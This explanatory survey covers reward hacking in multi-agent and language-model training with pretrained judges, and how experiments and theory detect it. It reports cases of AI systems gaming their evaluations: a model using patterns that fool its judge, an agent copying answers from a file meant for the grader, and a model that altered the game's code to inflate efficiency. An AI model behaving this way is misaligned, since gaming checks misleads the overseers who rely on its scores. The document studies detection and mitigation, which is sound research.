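|---|---|---|
| Episodes in which both agents accepted without the log | 65.0% | 1.0% |
| Verdicts that accepted without the log | 72.5% | 5.5% |
| Own tasks solved | 87.0% | 86.5% |
| Work accepted once the complete log had arrived | 92.0% | 92.3% |
| Incorrect work rejected | 25.0% | 70.4% |

The change appeared even when a trained agent was paired with an untrained one. The trained agent accepted without the log in 8.5% of its verdicts, while the untrained agent went on accepting as before.

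The last row is less impressive than it looks, because an agent that rejects everything when the log can't arrive also rejects all incorrect work. In the games where the log could arrive, Luo and colleagues' figures imply that agents approved incorrect work in about 7.5% of verdicts after training, down from about 9%. The training taught agents to follow the rule but did much less to help them spot mistakes.

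A strong incentive doesn't affect every model equally. In the original runs by Shi, Zhang and Yang on the same ten sequences, both agents accepted without the log in 82% of episodes with Claude Opus 4.6, but in only 14% with Gemma 4 31B. Both models solved most of their tasks, so under the formula both had a good reason to accept. The formula describes which verdict earns more points, but a model may still follow the rule and earn fewer.

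PROVE also needs a program that can check whether the required evidence arrived, and the agents must not be able to tamper with that check. This is possible for a log or a set of test results. Luo and colleagues note that the method doesn't cover rules whose evidence takes judgement to assess, such as a rule that a football team must really cooperate. Designers use pretrained judges for that kind of assessment.

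## How can experiments detect that a team is exploiting its score?

The most direct test is to compare the judge score with the task return throughout training. Designers can also check a trained team in new settings, replace one of its agents, or look for weaknesses in the judge before training starts. Most of the measurements below come from single language models, so it is less certain how well these tests work on teams.

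### Comparing the judge score with the task return

A rising judge score proves nothing on its own. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, describe a judge score as a sum:

judge score = true quality + bias + noise

Bias here means anything that systematically changes the score without changing the quality. In one V-GEPF training run, CLIP's average score for the football team rose after each change of instruction. If a score rises from 0.25 to 0.29, quality may have improved by 0.04, or it may have fallen by 0.01 while bias grew by 0.05. Scores for different instructions also aren't on a common scale, so a designer can't compare scores from before and after a change of instruction.

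Wang and colleagues define exploitation as a rise in average bias while average true quality stays level or falls. Checking for this requires a second curve that shows the task return from the same episodes.

A gap between the two curves is normal early in training, because shaping is supposed to raise the score before the first success. The gap becomes suspicious if it persists once the agents regularly reach high-scoring states. Too few test episodes can also hide rare successes. A team that opens the door in 1% of episodes has a 37% chance of failing in all of 100 test episodes, and would then look like a team that never opens it.

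The definition also misses exploitation that grows alongside real success, as it did in the drawer experiment. Counting the episodes that scored highly but failed the task would have revealed that exploitation.

The task return can also be misleading. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) gave 13 language models multi-step computer tasks, such as finding entries in a log. He scored each run separately for a correct result and for signs of exploitation in the record of commands and files. One agent copied its answers from a file meant for the grading program. Its result was correct, so the run would have passed as an ordinary success if he had measured only the success rate. Exploitation rates ranged from 0% to 13.9% across models. When Thaman checked 50 flagged runs by hand, three were false alarms, and he found no exploits in 50 unflagged ones.

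These were single agents, but a designer could keep a similar record for a team. In football, for example, the record could show how many players touched the ball before each goal, because the goal alone doesn't show whether they cooperated.

### Using other judges when there is no task return

When a task has no reliable task return, the designer needs another reference. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) used a panel of three stronger judges: GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. They trained a single language model, Qwen2.5-7B, to answer medical and scientific questions. Each question came with a rubric, a list of weighted criteria for a good answer. The training judge decided which criteria an answer met, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria met.

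Every 25 training steps, Mahmoud and colleagues looked at the criteria that the training judge had newly credited since the last check. Their exploitation rate is

weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel judges reject / weight of all newly credited criteria

If the training judge newly credits ten equally weighted criteria and the whole panel rejects four of them, the rate is 40%. The rate was measured on 300 test questions in each subject.

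| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, a more accurate judge | 15% to 21%, no upward trend | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

The starting rates include ordinary mistakes that the model had not yet learned to exploit, so the increase is more informative than the level. Some of the increase could occur because real improvements run out, leaving ordinary mistakes as a larger share of the new credits. But answers also got worse on HealthBench, a separate medical test. The HealthBench score of the model trained with GPT-4o-mini peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the training judge's reward kept rising almost to the end.

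A panel that uses the same rubric can't detect what the rubric leaves out. After a model was trained on medical questions with the better judge, the panel preferred its answers to the untrained model's on 85.8% of questions when using the rubric. Without the rubric, the same three judges preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4%. The trained model's answers were more complete, but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise. About 90% of the rubric's weight rewarded including something, and less than 9% rewarded avoiding errors or unwanted content. A football instruction that mentions formation but not wasted possession could mislead every judge on a panel in the same way.

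Querying three large models at every check is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a measure that needs no judge. The model writes answers while it can see the rubric. The program then calculates the probability the model assigns to those answers with and without the rubric in its prompt. Suppose the average log-probability per token is −1.0 with the rubric and −1.2 without it. Subtracting the first from the second gives a gap of −0.2, which moves towards zero as the model learns to answer as if it had read the rubric.

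In all four training runs, this gap rose and fell with the panel's reward, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97. It peaked within 100 steps of the reward's peak, so a designer could have used it to decide roughly when to stop training. However, Mahmoud and colleagues trained only one model per setting, and the measure requires a model that can read a rubric, which a football policy can't do.

### Finding out when exploitation began

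Testing a detector requires runs in which the researcher knows when exploitation started. Wang and colleagues achieved this by adding a known bias to the judge themselves. In their environment, CHERRL, one judge grades an answer against a rubric, while another checks for an irrelevant feature, such as particular words or praise for the answer itself. The reward is

grade + 0.5 × b

where b is 1 if the feature is present and 0 otherwise. The grade on its own serves as the measure of true quality.

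Wang and colleagues define the start of exploitation as the first step at which the average gap between reward and grade is large enough and the feature is common enough among the top-scoring answers. A gap of 0.10, for example, means that 20% of answers received the bonus. The researchers tried 12 combinations of thresholds and chose the starting step that came up most often.

In one experiment, a small language model, Qwen3-4B, was trained with four biases on each of two datasets, and it learned to exploit six of the eight. A second language model then searched the training logs for the start of exploitation. It had the prompts, rubrics, answers and total scores, but not the separate grades and bonuses. It compared early answers with late ones, proposed a feature that might be raising the score, counted how often that feature appeared and narrowed down when it became common.

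| Dataset and bias | Odds ratio in the first 60 steps | Start of exploitation (step) | Detector's estimate (step) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions, self-praise | 0.53 | 478 | 482 |
| Following instructions, fixed format | 0.86 | 301 | 383 |
| Following instructions, particular words | 1.09 | 116 | 132 |
| Health questions, self-praise | 0.57 | 460 | 454 |
| Health questions, particular words | 0.91 | 91 | 86 |
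| Health questions, friendly tone | 1.02 | 68 | 75 |

The estimates of when exploitation began were off by 20 steps on average, mostly because the fixed format spread gradually. General-purpose coding agents also detected the exploitation in all six runs, but their estimates were less precise. A simpler monitor, which examined three answers at each of 16 steps without comparing them over time, missed the exploitation in three of the six runs. Giving it the scores as well didn't help.

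The odds ratio compares how common a feature was in successful and unsuccessful answers. A ratio above 1 means the feature was more common in successful ones. Within each dataset, the model exploited a feature sooner if its ratio was higher, perhaps because training reinforced the feature along with good answers. If teams behave similarly, a formation that often accompanies good play would be easier to exploit than a habit unrelated to good play.

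All six runs contained exploitation, so this comparison doesn't show how often the detector raises false alarms. Each run also had only one added bias, and its effects were visible in the text. Spotting a suspicious pattern in the movements of eleven players could be much harder.

### Removing the shaping and changing the surroundings

After training, the designer can fix the policies and count only the task reward. This doesn't change how the agents behave, but it stops a high shaping return from hiding a low task return. Continuing to train on the task reward alone tests whether the behaviour lasts without the shaping reward. This second test can fail to detect exploitation by a team that never completes the task. Agents standing beside their switches receive zero task reward whatever they do nearby, so they may stay there even after the shaping reward is removed.

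New layouts can reveal exploits that depend on details of the training environment. Suppose agents in the switch room have learned to stand where a low camera makes them appear to be on their switches. If the designer moves the camera, the judge score falls while the task return stays at zero. But if the judge gives a high score to any agent next to a switch, agents can exploit that in every layout. The designer therefore has to compare the judge score with the task return in the new layouts too.

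A low task return in a new layout doesn't prove exploitation, because agents often fail to generalise for reasons unrelated to it. Urgun's results for GARDEN show whether a reward program transfers to new settings, not whether a trained team does, so they don't help distinguish exploitation from ordinary failure to generalise.

A designer can test agents with unfamiliar partners by training several teams separately and exchanging their members. Suppose each of three teams earns 100 on average with its own members but only 40 in mixed pairs. The scores then depend on having a particular partner. The cause could be an exploit, such as two agents that learned to pose together for the judge, or a harmless convention. In Lin and colleagues' Two-Switch task, for example, either agent can use either switch. If the orange agent goes left in one team and the green agent goes left in another, a mixed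 pair may both go left, although both original teams solved the task properly.

Agents trained together often develop conventions that new partners don't share. Carroll and colleagues found that Overcooked agents trained only with copies of themselves did much worse with human partners. A drop in performance with new partners is therefore a reason to look at the episodes more closely, but it doesn't show that the team exploited its score.

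### Replacing one agent

To find out whether the result depends on a particular agent, a designer can replace it with one that stands still or acts at random:

contribution of agent i = return of the full team − return with agent i replaced

Suppose the orange agent triggers both switches in Two-Switch, earning the team 2 points without help from the green agent. Replacing the green agent with an idle one leaves the return at 2, so the green agent's contribution is zero. Replacing the orange agent instead lowers the return to zero, so its contribution is 2. Neither the full team's judge score nor its task return would show this difference.

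The same replacement can test the judge. In the original switch room, the door can't open if agent B stays in the middle of the room, so every high judge score in those episodes is a false positive and can be counted without labelling the pictures. If the score falls only from 0.8 to 0.7 when B is idle, it depends very little on whether the agents cooperate. In football, if replacing one player lowers the CLIP score but not the number of goals, that player may be doing more to improve the diagram given to CLIP than to help the team play well.

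The test can underestimate an agent's contribution when a teammate could do the same work. Suppose a kitchen's single pot limits the team to five soups, and either cook could make all five alone. Replacing either cook leaves the return unchanged, even if each normally does half the work. Replacing both at once would show that the team needs at least one of them.

Replacing an agent with an idle or random one can also overestimate the original agent's contribution. In Coordination Ring, the Overcooked kitchen with a narrow loop, an idle cook can block the way and reduce deliveries to zero, even if the original cook contributed nothing except staying out of the way. A random cook might block the loop less often but spoil more soup. Trying both replacements, with the idle cook placed out of the way, makes the result easier to interpret. Even then, the remaining agent may do badly because it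 has never had such a partner.

### How evenly rewards are shared and how closely actions match

The incentive-aware study by Urgun and Gungor defines three measures of how a reward program affects a team. Payoff imbalance compares the agents' shaping returns. If S_i is the discounted sum of agent i's shaping rewards in an episode with n agents, then

imbalance = Σ |S_i − S_j| / ((n − 1) × Σ |S_m|)

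The numerator sums over every pair of agents once, and the denominator sums over every agent. A small constant in the denominator, omitted here, prevents division by zero. The imbalance is 0 when all agents receive the same amount and 1 when one agent receives everything. If two agents have shaping returns of 30 and 10, the imbalance is 20/40 = 0.5.

Incentive alignment is the correlation between two agents' shaping rewards across time steps, averaged over all pairs of agents. It is close to 1 if the agents receive high rewards at the same time steps, and negative if one tends to receive high rewards when the other doesn't.

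Action coupling measures how well one agent's action predicts the other's at the same step:

coupling = I(A_i; A_j) / √(H(A_i) × H(A_j))

H is entropy, which measures how unpredictable an agent's actions are. I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one agent's action reduces uncertainty about the other's. With more than two agents, the program averages over all pairs. Suppose two cooks mirror each other's moves and use all four directions equally often. Each has an entropy of 2 bits, and their mutual information is also 2 bits, so their coupling is 2/√(2 × 2) = 1, the maximum, even if they deliver nothing.

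A good team can look bad on these measures. Suppose one cook receives 10 points for each of three onions and the other receives 10 points for fetching a dish, all at different moments in a ten-step period. This is a sensible way to divide the work, but without discounting, their shaping returns are 30 and 10, so the imbalance is 0.5. The correlation between their rewards is about −0.22.

A team that exploits its reward can get perfect values for imbalance, alignment and coupling. In the switch room, suppose each agent earns 0.1 for every step towards its switch, and both agents walk back and forth in unison, never reaching the switches or opening the door. They earn equal amounts at the same moments and their moves match exactly, so the imbalance is 0 and both alignment and coupling are 1.

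Urgun and Gungor plotted how the three measures changed during their searches in four Overcooked kitchens, but they don't give the values in the text. Coupling increased in all four kitchens and alignment in three. In Forced Coordination, where neither cook can serve a dish alone, imbalance fell substantially. The plots include only reward programs that led to at least a minimum task return, so they can't show whether the measures separate successful teams from exploitative ones. Urgun and Gungor present the measures as descriptions of behaviour, and the measures are more useful for choosing which episodes to watch than for deciding whether a team is exploiting its score.

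### Social metrics can be gamed too

Researchers also use broader measures of how well a group is doing. Gallego (2026), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, used four of them in Cleanup, a game with a polluted river and an orchard. Agents earn 1 point for each apple and pay 1 point each time they clean the river, but apples grow only if the river is clean enough. Efficiency is the group's total reward per time step. Equality is

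1 − Σ |R_i − R_j| / (2N × ΣR_i)

where R_i is agent i's return, N is the number of agents and the upper sum counts each pair in both directions. For returns of 30 and 10, equality is 1 − 40/160 = 0.75. The other two metrics are sustainability, which is higher when agents are still collecting rewards late in the game, and peace, which is higher when fewer agents have been temporarily removed by rivals.

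These metrics can distinguish failures that have the same total reward. If too few agents clean, the apples run out and sustainability is low. Equality is low when too many agents clean, because they earn less than those who collect the apples. Gallego had language models write and revise the program that controlled ten agents. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, average efficiency was 1.79 when the model received only the average reward after each attempt, and 2.75 when it also received the four metrics.

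In a separate test, Gallego asked another model, Claude Opus 4.6, to find ways of exploiting the set-up. The model wrote a program that altered the game instead of playing by its rules. Efficiency rose to 5.99, the highest of any program in the study, so a designer choosing a program by efficiency would have picked the exploit. Gallego found no such behaviour in the ordinary runs, where he hadn't asked for exploits.

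The programs could use this exploit because they had direct access to the running game. Ordinary football or cooking agents can't use it because they can only choose actions, although they could still learn to raise a social metric in unintended ways. For agents that write code, isolating the game from their programs would be a better defence than adding more metrics.

### Testing the judge before training

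Testing a judge before training can identify weaknesses to watch for, but it can't show that a team will exploit them. Measuring the judge's overall accuracy isn't enough. Before training, GPT-4o-mini wrongly credited only about 10% of all medical criteria, according to the panel's majority vote. By the end of training, the panel unanimously rejected 65% of the criteria that GPT-4o-mini had newly credited.

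Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tried to predict which of a judge's mistakes a language model would exploit first. A mistake can affect training only if the model produces the relevant pattern and the judge accepts it. They therefore multiply the two rates to get a pattern's exposure:

exposure = responses per step × share of responses with the pattern × share of those the judge accepts

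Their training used 256 responses per step. If 4% of responses contain a pattern that the judge accepts 60% of the time, the exposure is about 6.1 rewarded responses per step. A pattern that appears in only 1% of responses but is accepted 90% of the time has an exposure of about 2.3. Training should therefore find the first pattern sooner, even though the judge rejects it more often.

Lyu and colleagues trained the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B on maths problems, with a judge's verdict as its only reward. They used seven judges and 14 patterns known to fool such judges, including a lone punctuation mark and a bare claim that the answer is correct. The model produced these patterns on its own in only 19 of 174,760 responses, so the researchers first trained it on examples that contained them. They varied how common each pattern was across three versions of the model, so that a pattern's frequency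 didn't depend on how often the judges accepted it.

The model learned to exploit its judge in 12 of the 36 main runs. The middle column below shows how often each measure identified the pattern the model exploited first. The last column covers the 24 runs with the four main judges. It shows the chance that the measure ranked a pattern the model later exploited above one it didn't exploit. Guessing would give 0.5.

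| Measure | Correct predictions in 12 runs | Chance of correct ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 12 | 0.974 |
| Judge's false-positive rate for the pattern | 6 | 0.937 |
| How often the model produces the pattern | 2 | 0.847 |
| Judge's overall accuracy | Cannot distinguish patterns | 0.379 |

The model did not exploit less accurate judges more often. For instance, it exploited a judge with 0.979 accuracy in all three runs on hard problems, but a judge with 0.933 accuracy in only one of three. The more accurate judge was much more likely to accept a lone opening bracket as a correct answer.

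Lyu and colleagues also wrote down predictions before ten further runs, and exposure correctly predicted the first exploited pattern in nine of them. In six of these runs, the model had learned only two patterns, which made up 3% to 3.8% of its examples. They chose each pair so that either the false-positive rate or the frequency alone would predict the wrong pattern.

Exploitation occurred only on hard problems. The training method compares eight answers to the same problem and reinforces those that score above average. When honest answers usually fail, an accepted trick scores well above the average, and it affected training about 2.6 times as much as on easy problems. This is a concern for teams of agents because designers tend to use shaping when success is rare.

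A designer could estimate a team's exposure by letting untrained agents explore and having the judge score the states they reach. In the switch room, when two agents move at random, exactly one is on its own switch in about 7.7% of steps. If the judge wrongly accepts this state 10% of the time, it gives about 7.7 false rewards per 1,000 steps. Both agents are directly beside their switches in only 0.64% of steps, so even if the judge accepts that state 90% of the time, it gives only 5.8 false rewards per 1,000 steps. The designer would then check the picture with one agent on its switch first, even though the judge accepts it less often. Lyu and colleagues' experiments don't show that the rule holds for teams, whose members change one another's chances of reaching a state.

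The rule also predicts only which pattern appears first. In several runs, the team later switched to a pattern that the judge accepted more often. A designer can also calculate exposure only for patterns that somebody has already thought of. Altered recordings, like those Huang and colleagues played backwards, can suggest some candidates, but trained agents may reach states that untrained agents never visit. The designer should therefore repeat the test during training, using new states from the current team.

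## What can theory say about when a score will mislead?

Experiments reveal exploitation that has already happened or tricks that somebody has thought of. Theorists ask more generally when training can raise a score without lowering the task return. They study proxies, meaning any rewards that stand in for the task reward, so their results cover both judge scores and hand-written rewards. Their theorems concern a single agent, but parts of them also apply to teams.

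### When is a score completely safe?

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy hackable if some policy has a higher proxy return but a lower task return than another policy. Otherwise, the proxy is unhackable. Two policies that tie under either reward don't make the proxy hackable.

Suppose the team in the switch room can follow three policies:

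| Policy | Average task return | Average judge score |
|---|---|---|
| Wander at random | 0 | 0.1 |
| Open the door in half of all episodes | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Wait beside the switches | 0 | 0.8 |

The judge and the task reward both rank opening the door above wandering. Waiting and wandering have the same task return, so the judge can rank them either way without contradicting the task reward. The only conflict is that the judge ranks waiting above opening the door, which is enough to make its score hackable.

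If the judge gave waiting a score of 0.6 instead, the disagreement would become a tie, and the score would be unhackable for these three policies. But agents can also change their policies slightly. A team that opens the door in 49% of episodes might score 0.59, and the judge would then rank it below waiting, although its task return is much higher.

Skalse and colleagues prove that, over all possible policies, the only unhackable proxies are those that give every policy the same return and those that rank all policies exactly as the task reward does. The task reward plus potential-based shaping is in the second group. Considering only policies with a nearly maximal proxy return doesn't help, because small changes are possible there too.

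The result is less discouraging for a finite set of policies, such as eight trained teams from which a designer picks one. Some useful unhackable proxy then always exists, apart from an unusual case that *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) identified, but the theorem does not guarantee that a particular judge is such a proxy. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that can clean any of three rooms, each worth 1 point. A proxy that counts only the attic and the bedroom never reverses the true ranking of two policies, but one that counts only the attic does, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms.

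The definition is so strict that a judge counts as hackable if it undervalues one excellent but obscure strategy, even though training would probably never find that strategy. Skalse and colleagues stress that a hackable proxy doesn't always lead to hacking. The definition also leaves out how training moves from one policy to the next, which often decides whether harm occurs.

### Why improvement can turn into decline

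Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) study that path in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*. Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They describe a policy by its visit frequencies, which are how often it takes each action in each state, with later visits counting for less. The policy's return is the sum of these frequencies, each multiplied by the reward for that action in that state.

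A policy can be represented as a point whose coordinates are its visit frequencies, and a reward as a direction in which the return increases. After removing differences that no policy can affect, the angle between two rewards measures how much they disagree. At 0°, they rank all policies identically. Below 90°, a small step in the proxy reward's direction also raises the task return.

However, visit frequencies have limits, since an agent can't take an action more than 100% of the time. Imagine an agent playing football that has the ball half of the time, whatever it does. When it has the ball, it passes with probability x. When it doesn't, it holds formation with probability y and otherwise runs into space. Let the judge score be 2x + y. The task return is 2x − y, because running into space is more useful than holding formation. The angle between these two rewards is about 53°.

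Training that follows the steepest path raises x twice as fast as y:

| Stage of training | x | y | Judge score | Task return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Player always passes | 1 | 0.75 | 2.75 | 1.25 |
| End | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 |

At first, better passing more than makes up for the lack of runs into space. Once the player always passes, it can raise the judge score only by holding the formation more often, so the task return starts to fall even though neither reward has changed. The best policy would always pass and always run into space, for a task return of 2.

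Karwowski and colleagues looked for such declines in small simulated problems, including grid worlds and randomly generated environments with up to 512 states. They made proxies by mixing the true reward with a random one, and the true return rose and then fell in 19.3% of their experiments. That figure depends on how they built the proxies, so it isn't an estimate of how often a pretrained judge would mislead an agent.

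### A rule for stopping early

They also derive a rule for stopping before the decline. After each training step, the designer divides the gain in proxy return by the distance the policy has moved in the space of visit frequencies. Training should stop before the first step for which

gain in proxy return / distance moved < L × sin(θ)

L is the fastest possible rate of gain, and θ is the largest angle the designer thinks could separate the proxy from the task reward. If the rate of gain falls below the threshold, at least one reward within θ of the proxy would get worse.

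In the football example, L is √5, or about 2.24, and sin(53°) is 0.8, so the threshold is about 1.79. The judge score rises at a rate of 2.24 until the player always passes, and at a rate of 1 after that. The rule therefore stops training at the boundary, where the task return peaks on this path.

The designer has to know θ, or at least an upper limit on it. If the estimate were 20°, the threshold would be only 0.77, and training would continue into the decline. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the angle from the amount of data behind a learned reward, or from a few resource-intensive checks of the true reward. The designer also has to estimate visit frequencies, which is demanding and imprecise in large environments.

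The rule prevented every decline in their experiments, where they knew the correct angle. But it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the type and size of the environment. It has to prevent a decline for every reward within the angle, so it often stops when the actual task return would have kept rising. The loss was smaller when the proxy was close to the true reward. The rule therefore makes most sense when a decline would be much worse than a missed improvement.

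### When the largest errors dominate

The rule covers every reward within a certain angle, whatever kind of mistakes the judge makes. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) instead treats the score as true quality plus a random error. It finds that the effect of selecting only the highest scores depends on how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger.

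Suppose a state's score is its quality plus an independent error, and both are normally distributed with mean 0. If the standard deviation is 1 for quality and 0.5 for error, a state's expected quality is 0.8 times its score. A score of 5 implies an expected quality of 4, and a score of 6 implies 4.8. Strong selection for high scores therefore still finds better states on average, although their scores overstate their quality.

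Now suppose the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of a large error shrinks more slowly than any exponential function. For example, the error might exceed x with probability 1/x³, for x of at least 1. One in 1,000 states then has an error above 10, while a true quality of 10 practically never occurs. States that score above 10 have an average quality of only about 0.3, and those that score above 100 average about 0.03, which is hardly better than picking states at random.

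Even a very accurate judge can have this problem. El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest that, for errors of this general kind, a score that has a 0.99 correlation with true quality may be unsafe for selecting anything narrower than the top 14%.

In these examples, the highest-scoring states are of about average quality. The worst states can score highest only if the error depends on quality. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which worse states have heavier-tailed errors, so expected quality falls without limit as selection gets stricter. A judge could behave like this if it most overrated the strangest failures.

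Developers of language models usually try to limit such errors with a penalty for moving away from the starting policy. The penalty is based on the KL divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that heavy-tailed errors can make this penalty fail. With the same 1/x³ errors, a policy can add at least 10 to its average score by producing errors above 1,000 in 1% of its outputs, with a KL divergence of about 0.15. It can get the same gain by producing errors above 1,000,000 in one output in 100,000, with a KL divergence of about 0.0003. The average score can therefore rise a lot while the policy barely changes and its outputs are no better. The penalty does work if the errors are light-tailed and independent of quality.

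Kwa and colleagues tested two small reward models for text and found scores that looked mostly light-tailed, though one result on random strings of text was ambiguous. They also point out that errors in practice are probably not independent of quality, so even light tails don't guarantee a good result.

A fixed range, such as that of a cosine or a grade from 1 to 5, limits how large a score's errors can be, but there can still be false positives at the top of the range. In the earlier example with 10,000 possible endings, 91% of the high-scoring ones were failures, although no single error had to be large.

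### Scores that work only for familiar behaviour

A judge may be accurate for ordinary behaviour but wrong about the behaviour that agents learn in training. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) build their theory around this possibility in *Correlated Proxies*. They start with a reference policy and require only that the proxy and the task reward have a positive correlation r over the states and actions that this policy visits. They define reward hacking as occurring when training on the proxy produces a policy with a lower task return than the reference policy.

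One of their examples has several autonomous cars among human drivers. The goal is to shorten journeys, and the proxy is average speed. In normal traffic, higher speeds mean shorter journeys. After training on the proxy, the autonomous cars blocked the on-ramps, so traffic on the motorway moved quickly while the cars behind them waited indefinitely. Human drivers almost never do this, so the correlation in normal traffic did not reveal the problem.

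Laidlaw and colleagues prove a lower limit on how much the task return must improve:

gain in task return ≥ (gain in proxy return − √((1 − r²) × χ²)) / r

Both gains are measured relative to the reference policy, in standard deviations of the corresponding reward under that policy. The chi-squared divergence χ² measures how much the visit frequencies have changed. It is the sum of (new frequency)² / (old frequency) over all states and actions, minus 1, so it grows quickly when a policy does something that used to be rare.

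With r = 0.9, suppose a football team's judge score rises by 0.4 standard deviations. If the team achieved this by doubling the time spent on something that the reference team did 20% of the time, the square root of χ² is 0.5, and the task return must have risen by at least 0.20 standard deviations. If it instead spent 5% of its time on something that the reference team did 0.1% of the time, the square root is 1.55 and the lower bound is −0.31, so the task return may have fallen.

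The remedy is to subtract a multiple of √χ² from the proxy return during training. A second network estimates the divergence by learning to tell the two policies' visits apart. Laidlaw and colleagues compared this with the more common penalty on differences in how the policies choose actions. These are the median true returns over five training runs, with traffic and insulin results in thousands:

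| Training | Traffic | Pandemic control | Insulin dosing | Watering tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 5.86 |
| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 2.35 |
| Proxy, χ² penalty on actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 6.24 |
| Proxy, χ² penalty on visits | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 9.17 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | 8.54 |

Penalising visits worked better because small changes in actions can add up. In the insulin task, a policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step let patients' glucose levels drift far outside the healthy range. However, the table reports each method at its best penalty strength, which a designer can't find without measuring the true return.

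Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, train against the worst task reward consistent with the correlation. They derive a slightly different lower limit, 0.23 instead of 0.20 in the first football case. They report better worst-case returns than Laidlaw and colleagues' method in five environments.

Both limits hold only if the new policy never does anything that the reference policy never did. This is a problem when rewards are sparse. If the reference team never opens the door, its task reward is always zero, and there is no correlation to measure. A designer would need a reference team that sometimes succeeds, perhaps one that follows a simple script. The penalty would then discourage strategies very different from that team's, including better ones.

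### What carries over to teams?

All these theorems apply directly to a centrally controlled team, because it acts as a single large agent. Whether they apply to agents that act separately depends on the theorem.

The result on unhackable proxies probably also holds when there are several agents. It depends on small changes to a policy causing small changes in its return, which is still true when each agent controls only its own actions. Neither Skalse and colleagues nor *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves the result for separate agents, but the argument seems to work if one judge scores the whole team.

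The stopping rule and the correlation-based limits compare two policies, regardless of how the agents learned them. They therefore also hold for a team with a single judge score, if the designer measures how often each combination of actions occurs in each state. This measurement quickly becomes impractical as the team grows.

Measuring each agent separately is easier, but it can miss coordination that exploits the judge. Suppose each agent in the reference team stands beside its switch 10% of the time, independently of its partner, so both are there together 1% of the time. In a new team that has learned to pose for the judge, each agent still stands beside its switch 10% of the time, but always at the same time as its partner. Each agent's individual χ² is therefore 0, while χ² for the two positions together is 1. With r = 0.9, the judge score would have to rise by more than 0.44 standard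 deviations before the formula guaranteed any improvement in the task return.

Separate agents also can't reach every mixture of joint behaviour. In Two-Switch, a central program could toss a coin to decide which agent goes left and which goes right. If each agent tosses its own coin, they go to the same switch half the time. The unreachable mixtures leave gaps in the set of possible visit frequencies. Karwowski and colleagues' claim that their rule picks the best stopping point relies on gains slowing steadily, which these gaps can disrupt. The rule would still prevent a decline, but it might stop training much too early.

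Giving each agent its own judge score causes a further problem, because whether that score matches the task reward can depend on what the partner does. A score that rewards agent A for going left is helpful while B goes right, but if B learns to go left, the score leads A to the same switch as B. The correlation between score and task reward that the designer measured before B changed no longer applies.

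Private observations make the comparison even harder. According to Garrido-Merchán, a team with private observations and a shared reward can be converted exactly into a single-agent problem, but the conversion requires knowing how the environment works and what each agent will observe, so it is mainly useful for planning, not for agents that have to learn by trial and error. He also notes that noisy independent learning can settle on the equilibrium that is safer for an agent unsure of its partner, even when another equilibrium would be better for everyone. A team can therefore do poorly even if its score ranks every joint policy correctly.

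A brief search of recent preprints found no theorem from 2025 or 2026 that extends these results on misleading scores to agents that learn separately, although a wider search might find one.
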